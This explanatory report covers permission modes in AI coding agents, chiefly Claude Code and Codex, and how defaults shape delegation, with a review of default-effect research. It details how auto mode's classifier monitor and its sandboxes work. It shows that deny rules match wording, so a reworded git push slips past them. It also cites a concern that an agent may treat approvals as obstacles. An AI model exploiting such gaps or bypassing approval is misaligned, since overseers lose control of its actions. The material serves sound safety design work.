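# How default permission settings in AI agents affect what users delegate

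## What do permission settings control?

An AI agent is a system that uses tools, such as a terminal or a web browser, to take actions towards a goal. Coding agents edit files and run commands in a programmer's project. Computer-use agents operate a browser or a desktop through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Because an agent can delete a file or send an email, developers let the user decide which actions need permission. They usually do this through a permission mode, a setting that determines which kinds of action run without the user's approval. Developers normally ship a product with a default mode, which applies unless the user chooses another.

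Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a convenient example because it has six such modes and long public documentation for them.

### The agent loop and the approval prompt

An agent works in a loop. The user types a request, and a language model reads it and writes a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as reading a file or running a command. The program around the model carries out the action and returns the result. The model then writes another tool call, and this continues, as Anthropic describes it, until the task is complete. In an example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a user asks for a "like" button, and the agent reads the existing code, makes the edit, runs the tests and hands back the result. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that, in the sessions it covers, one user message led to about ten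 actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

The model only writes tool calls, and the program decides whether to run each one. An approval prompt interrupts the loop after the model writes a call and before the program runs it. Anthropic's example of a typical prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command (`npm test`) and four options: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to auto mode; and no. If the user refuses and types a comment, the model receives the comment as the reason and continues. If the user refuses without a comment, the agent normally stops and waits.

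Two of those four options change which prompts the user sees later. People therefore adjust their permission settings in the middle of work, often while trying to get a test to run, as well as in a settings menu.

### The six modes

The table is based on the current version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. A "subagent" is an agent that the main agent starts to do part of the work.

| Mode | What runs without asking the user | What Anthropic recommends it for |
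|---|---|---|
| Manual | File reads inside the working directories, and a few other actions such as starting a subagent | Sensitive work, unfamiliar code |
| Accept-edits | Reads, file edits and common filesystem commands, such as moving or copying files | Repeated changes to code the user is reviewing |
| Plan | Reads, plus commands that a second model approves where auto mode is available | Exploring a project before changing it |
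| Auto | Everything, with background checks by a second model | Long tasks, fewer prompts |
| Don't-ask | Reads inside the working directories and pre-approved tools; the program refuses almost anything that would otherwise prompt | Automated scripts |
| Bypass | Everything | Isolated containers and virtual machines only |

Manual mode still has the internal name `default`, which is confusing, since most interactive sessions now start in auto mode.

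Both rows that say "everything" have exceptions. In auto mode, a second model (Anthropic calls it the classifier) reviews most commands and network actions before they run and can block them. Reads and ordinary edits inside the working directory skip this review. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results of those calls, so hostile text on a web page cannot reach it directly. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to prompting the user for approval. In bypass mode, no model reviews the actions, but the program still prompts the user before a few of them, such as a command that would delete the user's home directory. Users can turn off that prompt too.

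Users who want fewer prompts can also enter auto mode slightly more easily than bypass mode. The September 2026 version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a keyboard shortcut that switches a terminal session between modes. Users can reach auto mode this way without any confirmation, but they can reach bypass mode only if they enabled it when starting the session. The first time, they must also accept a warning about responsibility for what the agent does.

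### Rules, sandboxes and managed settings

A mode sets a baseline, and users can add rules for particular tools or commands. An allow rule lets a named kind of action run without asking, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the action. According to Anthropic, the program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. A deny rule for every command that begins with `aws` (a tool for controlling Amazon's cloud services) therefore blocks even a harmless listing command that has its own allow rule.

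Deny rules apply in every mode, including bypass mode. Allow rules have no effect in bypass mode because everything they would permit already runs. In auto mode, the program ignores very broad allow rules, such as one for any Python command, because they would let the agent run arbitrary code without review. Narrow allow rules still apply in auto mode.

Rules match the text of a command rather than its effect, so a rule that refuses commands beginning with `git push` does not block `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. For a limit that does not depend on wording, Anthropic points users to a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses that the agent's commands can reach. The sandbox is separate from the mode, which controls whether the program asks before running a command. A user can combine the two by staying in manual mode and letting sandboxed commands run without prompts.

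A plain-language instruction such as "don't push" influences what the model tries to do but doesn't change the program's permission rules. In auto mode, the classifier will treat the instruction as a reason to block a push. But the instruction can be lost when the program condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

Finally, an organisation's administrator can use managed settings to choose the mode in which all members' terminal sessions start, and to remove auto mode or bypass mode altogether. Both are set in the same file, but the starting mode is a default, because members can still switch away from it, while removing a mode is a restriction. If people stop using a mode they can no longer select, that is no evidence of how strongly defaults influence them.

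When an individual runs an agent in a terminal, the developer's built-in default applies only if the user didn't type a permission mode when launching the session and no settings file specifies one. A mode typed at launch overrides one in a settings file.

### One task in four modes

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test, install a missing package and push the change (send it to the team's shared copy of the code). The package is already on the project's list of required packages. The agent makes eight tool calls. It reads two files, runs the tests, edits the code, installs the package, runs the tests again, commits the change (records it in the project's history) and pushes it. The example assumes no saved rules and no sandbox, and what happens at each step is based on Anthropic's documentation.

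| Tool call | Manual | Accept-edits | Auto | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read two files | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Run the tests | Asks | Asks | Second model reviews | Runs |
| Edit the code | Asks | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Install the package | Asks | Asks | Second model reviews | Runs |
| Run the tests again | Asks | Asks | Second model reviews | Runs |
| Commit the change | Asks | Asks | Second model reviews | Runs |
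| Push the change | Asks | Asks | Second model reviews | Runs |
| **Times the user is asked** | **6** | **5** | **0** | **0** |

The zero for auto mode holds only if the classifier approves all five actions it reviews. It normally would, because Anthropic says the classifier allows installing packages that the project already lists and pushing to the repository in use by default. It might not approve a push that overwrote the shared history or contained a password.

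Accept-edits mode saves the user only one prompt here because most of the interruptions in this task come from commands, and the mode covers only edits and simple file operations. On a task with thirty edits and one test run, the user would see far fewer prompts in accept-edits mode than in manual mode.

Saved rules can reduce the number of prompts almost as much as switching to auto mode does. If the programmer has saved allow rules for the four commands involved (test, install, commit and push) and gives the agent a similar task the next day, still in manual mode, the program asks only once, about the edit, because approval for file edits expires when the session ends. In accept-edits mode it would not ask at all. Manual is one of the two strictest-sounding modes, but here no second model checks the commands, as one would in auto mode. A single ask rule for pushes, by contrast, raises the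 number of prompts from zero to one in both auto and bypass mode. A person's mode is therefore a poor guide to how much of the agent's work that person checks.

### What delegation consists of

Delegation means letting an agent decide and act on part of a task without the user's judgement on each step. The number of prompts in the table above does not directly measure delegation, because a user can approve an action without having decided on it. In manual mode, the programmer approved six actions, but the agent chose the fix, the commands and the order.

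Anthropic tried to measure how users and the agent divide decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only about 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). A permission mode mainly controls whether the user gets a chance to refuse, and the agent has already done much of the deciding before any prompt appears.

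How much a permission setting could matter also depends on what determines an agent's autonomy. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers can deliberately choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from the model's capability. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) attributes autonomy to the model, the user and the product together. In both accounts, the default setting is one way the developer influences autonomy, and it could change four separate things.

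The most basic decision that permission settings can affect is whether to use an agent at all. A programmer who has to answer six permission prompts for a small fix may give up on the tool, while a cautious one may refuse to install anything that pushes code without asking, so a permissive default could raise or lower use. Counts of users or sessions are the obvious measure, but they exclude people who never tried the product and depend on many things besides permissions. Anthropic reports that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, when the product still required manual approval by default.

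A setting could also change which tasks people hand over. Anthropic's study of the 400,000 sessions sorted them into nine kinds of work and found that the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over the seven months, while the share spent deploying, running and monitoring software rose from 14% to 21%. These figures leave out the tasks that users kept for themselves, so it is hard to say whether people became more willing to delegate or just had different work to do.

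Another way to gauge what people delegate is to count merged code changes, which are those a team has accepted into its shared project. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) uses a similar measure, the number of pull requests (proposed changes) that users ship. These counts give a one-line correction the same weight as a rewritten payment system. They also leave out work that produces no code, such as writing and data analysis, which made up about a fifth of sessions by April 2026.

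Permission settings also affect how long an agent runs unattended. Anthropic measures turn duration, the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and has barely changed. At the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, duration nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic calls the measure imperfect because a faster model shortens a turn and a harder task lengthens it, even if the user's willingness to delegate stays the same. A user may also be watching during a long turn. Counting actions per message removes the effect of model speed, but it gives reading a file the same weight as deleting a database.

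The remaining quantity is how closely anyone checks the agent's actions, and the available measures of it depend heavily on the permission mode. One is the share of sessions that run without any manual approval. This measure cannot distinguish auto mode from bypass mode, because both can produce zero prompts, and it counts a session as checked even if the user clicked "yes" without reading. Another is how often users interrupt the agent mid-task. Users in manual mode rarely need to interrupt because they can refuse the next prompt, so a rise in interruptions may mean closer attention or just fewer prompts. Neither measure includes the checking done by a programmer who lets the agent edit freely and reads all the changes afterwards, which is how Anthropic suggests using accept-edits mode.

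When a developer changes the default from manual to auto mode, the share of sessions without manual approval should rise almost at once, because everyone who does nothing gets the new mode. That alone would be a minor finding. The more important question is whether people who start in auto mode go on to use the agent more, give it larger tasks, leave it alone for longer and review its work less carefully. People who start in manual mode might reach the same point anyway, by saving a few allow rules and then choosing "switch to auto mode" from a prompt.

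## What do agent products allow by default?

Claude Code's default settings today let it run tests, install packages and push code without asking first. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can by default edit files and run local commands on its own, but it stops before it uses the internet. Both products also offer looser and stricter modes, so they differ most for people who never change the settings.

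### Starting settings compared

The table is based on the two companies' documentation and release notes, which cover Claude Code up to November 2026. Claude Code has a special configuration for organisations that need to comply with HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records.

| Product | Runs without asking the user | What happens to everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor | Reads and ordinary edits in the project, and whatever the classifier allows | The classifier blocks it; after repeated blocks, the user decides |
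| Claude Code under the HIPAA configuration | Reads in the project and a few other actions | The user decides |
| Claude Code run from a script | Reads in the project and pre-approved actions | The program refuses |
| Codex | Reads, edits and routine commands in the workspace | The user decides |
| Claude in Chrome, used from VS Code | Actions on sites the user has allowed for the session | The user decides |
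| Computer use in Claude Code's desktop app, as introduced in March 2026 | Nothing, and the user must first switch the feature on | The user decides on each action |

In the earlier example of fixing a failing test, Claude Code asked the user six times in manual mode and not at all in auto mode. Codex on its default setting would ask at least twice, because installing a package and pushing code both use the internet. The edit and the test runs are local, so Codex would normally do them without asking.

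Codex can ask for approval less often than manual mode because its starting policy, `on-request`, lets the agent work freely inside a sandbox and ask only when it needs to go beyond it. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system enforces this sandbox, which usually limits the agent to the current project, and network access is off by default. Claude Code's auto mode has no such boundary where it must ask the user, since the classifier can approve network actions too.

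OpenAI's rough counterpart to auto mode is Auto-review. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it replaces the person at the edge of the sandbox with a reviewing agent and leaves the sandbox unchanged. In April 2026, OpenAI wrote on its alignment blog that the reviewer weighs the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the action's likely impact. The company said it uses a separate agent because the main agent is trying to finish the task, which puts some pressure on it to treat an approval as another obstacle.

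However, OpenAI's *Permission modes* recommends starting most tasks in Ask for approval, which is always available. In the ChatGPT desktop app, which includes Codex, a user who wants Auto-review or Full access (no sandbox and no approval prompts) must first enable it in the general settings. This adds the mode to the permission menu, but the user must still select it, and existing chats keep their current mode.

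New terminal sessions in Anthropic's Claude Code start in auto mode, so most people never need to switch to it from manual mode. One press of a keyboard shortcut switches from auto to manual, while switching back takes three presses, through accept-edits and plan mode, or four if the user has enabled bypass mode. The switch to manual lasts for one session, and a user who wants manual mode every time has to add a line to a settings file.

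Computer-use features have stricter defaults than coding agents. When Anthropic added computer use to Claude Code's desktop app so the agent could open programs and click through them, it left the feature off by default. Once turned on, the agent asks before each action, so in practice the user has to stay and watch. When used from VS Code, Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome, also asks before browser actions, but a user can allow a site for the session and not be asked the same question again.

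### Four kinds of starting setting

Codex asks for permission by default, and so did Claude Code until August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls that earlier default "purposefully conservative". Products with this kind of default can differ widely in how often they ask. A programmer might find six prompts for a small fix tiresome but hardly notice two.

Claude Code now acts unless told otherwise, subject to the classifier. Since early November, the same has been true of agents that developers create with the setup assistant for Managed Agents, another Anthropic product. The assistant gives a new agent's built-in tools a policy described as "Judge risky actions". According to Anthropic's changelog (the list of changes in each release), a developer can opt out by saying "run without asking". That reduces checking, whereas a Claude Code user who opts out of auto mode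 by switching to manual mode gets more of it.

Another design, called active choice, sets no default and makes the user choose at setup. Claude Code doesn't do this for the permission mode, but it does ask the user to choose the first time an agent in auto mode tries to read a file outside the project. The user can allow or block all such reads permanently, or allow or refuse just that one. Anthropic added the option to allow a single read on 28 September 2026. Before then, it seems, a user who wanted the agent to read one file had to allow all such reads permanently. Designers can't avoid influencing an active choice, because they decide which answers to offer.

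### When an administrator chooses the default

Administrators set the remaining kind of default through managed settings. To an employee, it works much like the developer's default, because somebody else chose it. Garner Health, a customer that Anthropic names, used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. These employees would appear in usage data as auto mode users, though a handful of colleagues may have made the decision.

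Codex keeps an administrator's preferences in a configuration file and restrictions in a requirements file. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* gives examples of both from the company's own use of the agent. OpenAI's requirements file allows only sandbox modes that can't write outside the workspace. Its configuration file turns on Auto-review, so a model reviews the requests that users review by default.

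Managed settings also limit the effect of a developer's change to the default. If a Team administrator had set a starting mode before August 2026, it stayed the same when Anthropic changed the built-in default. Organisations under the HIPAA configuration still start in manual mode, and a terminal message tells members that auto mode isn't their organisation's default and how to switch. Members can select auto mode or even enable bypass mode.

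Administrators have gained more control during the year. If an administrator disables auto mode, sessions already using it now switch out of it when they receive the new setting. In older versions, those sessions stayed in auto mode until they ended. On 31 October, Anthropic also removed the approval prompt that members could see when their machines received Team and Enterprise settings from Anthropic's server.

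A project's settings can also override a user's own. For example, a project can make everyone who works on it start in plan mode. It can't choose auto mode or bypass mode, which protects people who download a stranger's code. But if a project file names auto mode, Claude Code ignores that value and uses its built-in default instead of the user's personal setting. The built-in default is now auto mode, so a user who had set manual mode would apparently still start in auto mode.

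### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic moved Claude Code from manual to auto mode over about six months.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Auto mode appears as an opt-in research preview on the Team plan |
| 18–22 May | Auto mode reaches the Pro plan |
| 1–5 June | It reaches customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft Foundry |
| 10 July | Anthropic declares it generally available |
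| 14 August | It becomes the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 25–28 September | It becomes the default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider |
| Week of 26 October | Planned start as the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team |

In the March preview, developers had to start the program with a special flag and then switch to auto mode with a keyboard shortcut. Anthropic still recommended using it in isolated environments. The mode was disabled in the desktop app unless an organisation turned it on. Auto mode reached more people in the following months, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026) and *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026).

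From July, users on Bedrock, Vertex and AWS also no longer had to enable auto mode before they could select it, but their sessions still started in manual mode until late September. Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (2026) lists the opening of auto mode "without opt-in" on these services as one of the main changes in that release. Anthropic's announcement a month after the release says that auto mode "remains opt-in for now" on the same services, but the two texts probably use "opt-in" differently.

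By August, many users could already turn on auto mode in one short step, and the change of default removed that step. Some of the people most interested in auto mode had already adopted it before the change, which affects any before-and-after comparison.

### Who was switched in August

Anthropic announced the change on 7 August, one week before it took effect. The result for a user on the Pro, Max or Team plan depended on whether anyone had already chosen a starting mode.

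Users with no starting mode in their settings were switched automatically and notified. The terminal showed a message at the top of one session, and VS Code showed a card on the new-conversation screen until the user dismissed it.

People who had set a different starting mode for themselves kept it. Some also got a one-time prompt asking whether they wanted to change to auto mode, but their setting stayed in place unless they accepted, according to Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026). The announcement's promise that "nothing changes" for people with a pinned default is slightly confusing alongside the prompt, but both can be true because users had to opt in to the change.

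Members of a Team organisation whose administrator had set a starting mode kept that mode.

The August change didn't apply to customers on Enterprise plans, the Claude API (which lets other software call the model directly) or the cloud services. These customers could still choose auto mode, and Enterprise administrators could make it the default for their members. Anthropic said it wanted to give administrators time to review the change.

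Under these rules, users kept manual mode only if they had set it in a settings file. Until August, a programmer who liked manual mode had no reason to do that, because it was already the default. On 14 August, Claude Code switched programmers who had left it unset, along with people who had never thought about permissions. Some of the people it switched would have chosen manual mode if asked, but the settings files don't show how many.

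A researcher who treats everyone on a Pro plan as switched to auto mode on 14 August would misclassify some people. The new default required a recent version of the program, so users who hadn't updated stayed in manual mode. Sessions also fall back to manual mode when auto mode is unavailable, which happens with older models such as Opus 4.5 or when Anthropic temporarily turns it off from its own servers.

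### The later extensions

Anthropic had planned to extend the new default to the remaining customers "in the coming month", but this took about seven weeks from the announcement. On 25 September the default reached people who use Claude Code through other providers or with usage reporting switched off. By 28 September it covered interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider, except for organisations under the HIPAA configuration. On 29 September Anthropic extended the one-time prompt to people on other providers whose personal settings named a different mode.

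On 7 August, Anthropic stopped charging Pro, Max, Ultra and Team users for the tokens (units of text) that the classifier uses, and it planned to do the same for its other customers when it switched them. According to its current documentation, however, classifier calls still count as usage on Enterprise plans, the API and the cloud services, unless Anthropic's server checks the actions as part of the session's ordinary requests.

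By the end of September, auto mode was the default in Claude Code in the terminal and VS Code for customers on the Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise plans. On 22 October, Anthropic added a note to its August announcement about a separate set of products, which it described as "most Claude apps". Auto mode would become the default there the following week on the Pro, Max and Team plans, with Enterprise to follow after an email to administrators. An Enterprise employee could therefore start in auto mode in the terminal while still approving actions by hand in a Claude app.

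Anthropic didn't list the apps in the note, so it is unclear, for example, whether computer use on the desktop still requires approval before each action, as it did in March.

Claude Code also now suggests auto mode in more places to people who kept manual mode. Since 23 September, a command that reviews a user's recent sessions can recommend auto mode and estimate how many prompts it would have handled. The option to "switch to auto mode" on the approval prompt for a shell command was also added after the August default, judging by the version numbers in Anthropic's documentation. Users who later move from manual to auto mode may do so partly because of these suggestions, as well as their own experience.

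### Did OpenAI withhold automatic approval from GPT-5.6?

The August change prompted a comparison with OpenAI. Hall writes in *PSA*, an item on the technology site 9to5Mac, that OpenAI was once cautious enough to hold back "auto mode" from the strongest version of GPT-5.6. If true, this would be an example of a company tightening permissions because a model had become more capable.

But Hall gives no date or source and doesn't name the version. "Auto mode" is also Anthropic's term, so he may have meant Auto-review or something else. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned to test both products, ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode, using software that was publicly available on 17 July 2026. If Hall meant Sol, OpenAI wasn't withholding Auto-review from it at that time. It may still have done so earlier, or with another version. I wouldn't rely on the remark without confirmation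 from OpenAI.

### Defaults that became stricter

The clearest reversal of a default involved Claude Code sessions run from a script. On 29 September, Anthropic made auto mode the default for some of these sessions: those that used a provider other than Anthropic or had usage reporting switched off. On 16 October, it changed their default back to manual mode. Because no user is present to approve actions in these sessions, manual mode blocks any action that needs approval unless the developer has approved it in advance or supplied another way to answer approval requests.

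Anthropic gave no reason in its changelog. It may have wanted consistency, because in the meantime the same script could start in different modes depending on the provider and on whether it reported usage data. It may also have been concerned about safety, since a mistaken approval by the classifier may go unnoticed for longer in a script. Developers who want auto mode in a script must now select it explicitly.

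Permissions for browser use from VS Code became stricter on 9 October. Until then, some sessions could act in the browser without a permission prompt, including those a user had connected by typing `@browser`. Anthropic said the change made VS Code consistent with the terminal.

Auto mode has become stricter in some ways, so "auto mode by default" meant slightly different permissions in November than in August. Since 23 September, where Anthropic's server does the checking, even read-only and sandboxed shell commands wait for review. Since 6 November, in some sessions that the server can't check, the program asks the user or refuses instead of falling back on its own classifier.

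OpenAI's tightening was different because it made users spell out what they were permitting without taking any permission away. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, a post on an independent blog, reported that the command-line version of Codex had dropped the `--full-auto` flag, which let the agent work inside the workspace sandbox with no approval step. Users can still get exactly the same behaviour by typing two settings, one for the sandbox and one for approvals, or by saving them in a configuration file.

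One recent change loosened permissions instead. On 9 November, Anthropic stopped showing approval prompts for actions taken by mods, add-ons that alter how Claude Code behaves. No prompt appears even if the user has written an ask rule for the action, although deny rules still apply.

### When nobody answers a prompt

Permission prompts also have a default for when the user doesn't respond. Traditionally, the agent waits. Anthropic has been replacing the wait with an automatic refusal, so that an unattended agent can continue with other work.

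Since 23 September, if a command in auto or bypass mode would delete an important directory, such as the user's home directory, the terminal prompt waits two minutes for a response and then refuses the command. Pressing any key stops the countdown. After three unanswered prompts in a session, the program refuses further commands of this kind immediately, until the user sends a new message. In November, Anthropic added a setting that refuses any action that would otherwise wait for approval.

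Developers may soon remove a permission prompt if it stops unattended work. On 3 November, Anthropic introduced a check that asked the user before a web or shell action sent their account's email address over the network. Six days later, it narrowed the check to a specific kind of shell command, which the program now refuses without asking. Anthropic said it made the change to keep other commands and scheduled runs from stopping at the prompt.

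These changes reduce the number of prompts without giving the agent more permissions. But they make it easier to leave an agent running, because one unanswered question no longer holds up the whole task.

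## How strong are default effects in other fields?

A default effect is the change in how many people end up with an option because it is the default. The best-known studies, by economists and psychologists, looked at pension plans, where the default determines whether a new employee saves, and at organ donation, where it determines whether someone who never registered a wish counts as a donor. The effect can reach 40 percentage points or more in those two fields. In other fields it is sometimes close to zero, and researchers disagree about the average.

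### Retirement saving and organ donation

In 1998 a large American company began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically. Employees hired earlier had to sign up. Madrian and Shea compared the two groups in *The Power of Suggestion* (2001). According to White's *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), they found that 86% of new employees took part when enrolment was the default, against 50% when it wasn't. This was not a randomised experiment, since the two groups joined at different times, but the gap is too large to be explained by a slightly different mix of recruits.

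The company put 3% of employees' pay into a money market fund, a safe investment with a low return, unless they chose otherwise. Many automatically enrolled employees kept both the rate and the fund, although few earlier employees had chosen that combination themselves. The default brought more people into the plan, but some of them would probably have saved more than 3% if they had had to enroll themselves.

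In their 2003 organ donation study, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. One group learned that residents were not donors unless they opted in, another learned that residents were donors unless they opted out, and a third had to choose without a default. Participants could change their status with a mouse click, so effort can explain very little of the result. White reports that 42% agreed to donate in the opt-in group, 82% in the opt-out group, and 79% in the group with no default.

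The group without a default is the most useful part of the design, because the 40-point gap between the two defaults doesn't show which one had more effect. The share of people who chose to donate was 3 points higher when donating was the default than when people had to decide for themselves, and 37 points lower when not donating was the default.

Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. Between 4% and 28% of people had agreed to be donors in countries where they had to opt in, while between 86% and nearly 100% counted as consenting in opt-out countries because they had not objected. Persuasion had much less effect. The Netherlands, an opt-in country of about 16 million people, sent out more than 12 million letters asking people to register, and the consent rate didn't change.

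These country figures describe registered consent rather than actual donations. When Johnson and Goldstein looked at actual donations and adjusted for differences in religion, education and transplant facilities, an opt-out default was associated with a rise from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people, or about 16%. Even under an opt-out default, families sometimes object, and doctors may hesitate to rely on consent that nobody actively gave. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a later review, treats presumed consent as one factor among many and calls for governments to invest in the health services that procure and transplant organs.

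### What is the average effect?

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared an opt-in version of a choice with an opt-out version. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which expresses a gap in standard deviations so that researchers can compare studies with different outcomes. For a yes-or-no choice this involves an arcsine formula:

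d = 2·arcsin(√p₁) − 2·arcsin(√p₂)

Here p₁ is the share of people who take an option when it is the default, and p₂ is the share who take it when it isn't. The effect size is about 0.86 for the organ donation experiment (82% and 42%) and about 0.80 for the retirement plan (86% and 50%).

The average effect size across all 58 datasets was 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, the default changed the choices of an average of 27 people in every hundred. An effect size of 0.68 is large by the standards of behavioural research. The same paper cites pooled estimates of 0.23 for interventions that promote healthy eating and 0.32 for telling households how their energy use compares with their neighbours'. The two classic studies found above-average effects, so people who know only those studies will expect too much from a typical default.

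Results also vary widely around the average. In 46 datasets the default clearly increased the share of people who took the preselected option, in ten it had no clear effect, and in two it reduced that share. Jachimowicz and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies rather than sampling chance. A company that sets a new default therefore can't predict its likely effect from the average. According to earlier research that the paper cites, people who design choices often mispredict the effect too.

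The 27 points are also limited to the difference between two opposite defaults, because the researchers left out comparisons with a group that had no default. The figure therefore doesn't show how far choices under either default are from what people would have chosen unprompted.

### The dispute over publication bias

Journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that finds nothing, and researchers are more likely to write it up. A pooled estimate can then be too high even if every study in it is reported honestly. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found instead that the missing studies were more likely to be ones with large effects. Adding eight hypothetical missing studies raised the average effect from 0.68 to 0.80. But they warn that one of their statistical tests is unreliable when results vary as much as these do.

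A larger argument began over nudges in general. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without forbidding any option, and leaves financial incentives largely unchanged. Defaults are one kind of nudge, and reminder letters are another. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) found an average effect of 0.43. Their data covered 447 effects from 212 publications, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026).

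Within months, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) replied with *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, which reanalysed the same data using a method that combines several models of how unpublished studies distort an average. The table shows their estimates of Cohen's d. "Structure" nudges, which include defaults, change how the options are arranged. "Information" nudges change what people know about the options, and "assistance" nudges, such as reminders, help people act on their intentions.

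| Type of nudge | Before correction | After correction | After correction, using only the most precise result from each study |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The paper's title fairly describes the information and assistance rows, where the corrected analysis gives evidence against any average effect. It fits the structure row less well. The corrected estimate there is 0.12, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.43, and the data are about equally likely whether or not an average effect exists. When only the most precise results are included, the data are about three times as likely if an average effect exists. Maier and colleagues call the evidence on structure nudges undecided and note that some nudges may work even where the average effect is zero. They give no separate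 estimate for defaults.

Some critics object to averaging such different studies at all. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, used the 0.43 figure as an example of what is wrong with meta-analysis in general, and said it chose the paper because it was typical. An average over plate sizes, tax letters and pension defaults doesn't describe the effect of any of them, even after correction for bias.

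### Do the effects survive outside journals?

A more direct way to deal with publication bias is to examine every trial an organisation has run, whether or not it was published. DellaVigna and Linos (2020) did this in *RCTs to Scale*, using the records of two American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas for government. After some exclusions, they had 126 randomised trials involving 23 million people. The average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points in these trials and by 8.7 points in 26 comparable trials from academic journals.

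Sample size was part of the reason. The typical group had 484 people in an academic trial and 10,006 in a government trial. A group of 484 is enough to reliably detect an effect of about six percentage points, but not one much smaller. A small trial of a weak nudge will therefore reach statistical significance only if chance inflates the measured effect. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that academic trials without a significant result had about a one-in-ten chance of being written up and published. In the final 2022 version of their paper, they attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication and most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves.

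Even the government figure may be slightly too high. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2024) found signs that the reports on these trials left out some unfavourable results, though the researchers describe the evidence as suggestive, not conclusive. Even when every trial is listed, a team can still emphasise the outcome that came out best.

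The government trials provide almost no evidence about defaults, so they don't show that default effects also shrink to a sixth of their published size, which would turn 27 points into four or five. The two units had changed a default in only one trial, and the researchers excluded it to keep the remaining nudges comparable. They explain that institutional constraints largely rule out default changes in government, and that defaults tend to have larger effects than the letters and emails the units mostly tested.

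Selective publication also distorts large effects less than small ones. Johnson and Goldstein had only about 54 people in each group, but the 40-point difference they found is more than four times the standard error for groups of that size, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The published average effect of defaults may well be too high, because nobody knows how many failed defaults went unreported, but selective publication does not explain the largest effects.

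### How much of the effect lasts?

The effect of a default can be large at first but modest ten years later. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Smaller than We Thought?*, using records from nine American workplace retirement plans. Several of the researchers had earlier published some of the best-known evidence for automatic enrolment.

"Smaller than We Thought? The Effect of Automatic Savings Policies" found that automatic enrolment raised saving by about 0.6% of income in the long run. A second default, which increases an employee's contribution rate every year unless the employee objects, added about 0.3%. These effects are small compared with the 36-point gap in participation because of what people do later. Many employees leave the company, sometimes before they are entitled to keep all of the employer's contributions, and they often withdraw their savings when they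 go. Many also opt out of the yearly increases. Meanwhile, people in plans without automatic enrolment tend to sign up over the years, which narrows the gap.

These findings are consistent with Madrian and Shea, who measured participation among recent recruits, but they show that a default's effect depends on when researchers measure it and what they count. For a coding agent, the share of sessions that start in auto mode corresponds to participation, and the amount of work people delegate over months corresponds to accumulated savings. A programmer who starts in manual mode can also catch up, as employees in the opt-in plans did.

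### Why do people keep the default?

Researchers have proposed three main causes of default effects. People may put off the effort of choosing, take the default as advice, or judge the other options by what they would lose in giving up the default.

The best evidence on effort and delay comes from *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018), a study of employees at a large mobile phone company in Afghanistan. The study randomly assigned them to a savings account that either took part of their salary automatically or took nothing unless they asked. Automatic saving raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as an offer to add 50% to whatever the employee saved.

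The researchers then ran further experiments to find out why. They concluded that the effect came largely from a preference for putting off unpleasant tasks, combined with the mental effort of thinking through different savings plans. Changing the setting was less of an obstacle than deciding what to change it to, so adding a convenient switch is unlikely to neutralise a default.

The Afghan study also found that employees who had saved by default came to view saving more favourably and were more likely to choose to save after the experiment ended. The default had apparently changed what they wanted, or at least shown them that they could manage on less pay. The effect outlasted the default, whereas much of it was lost in the American retirement plans.

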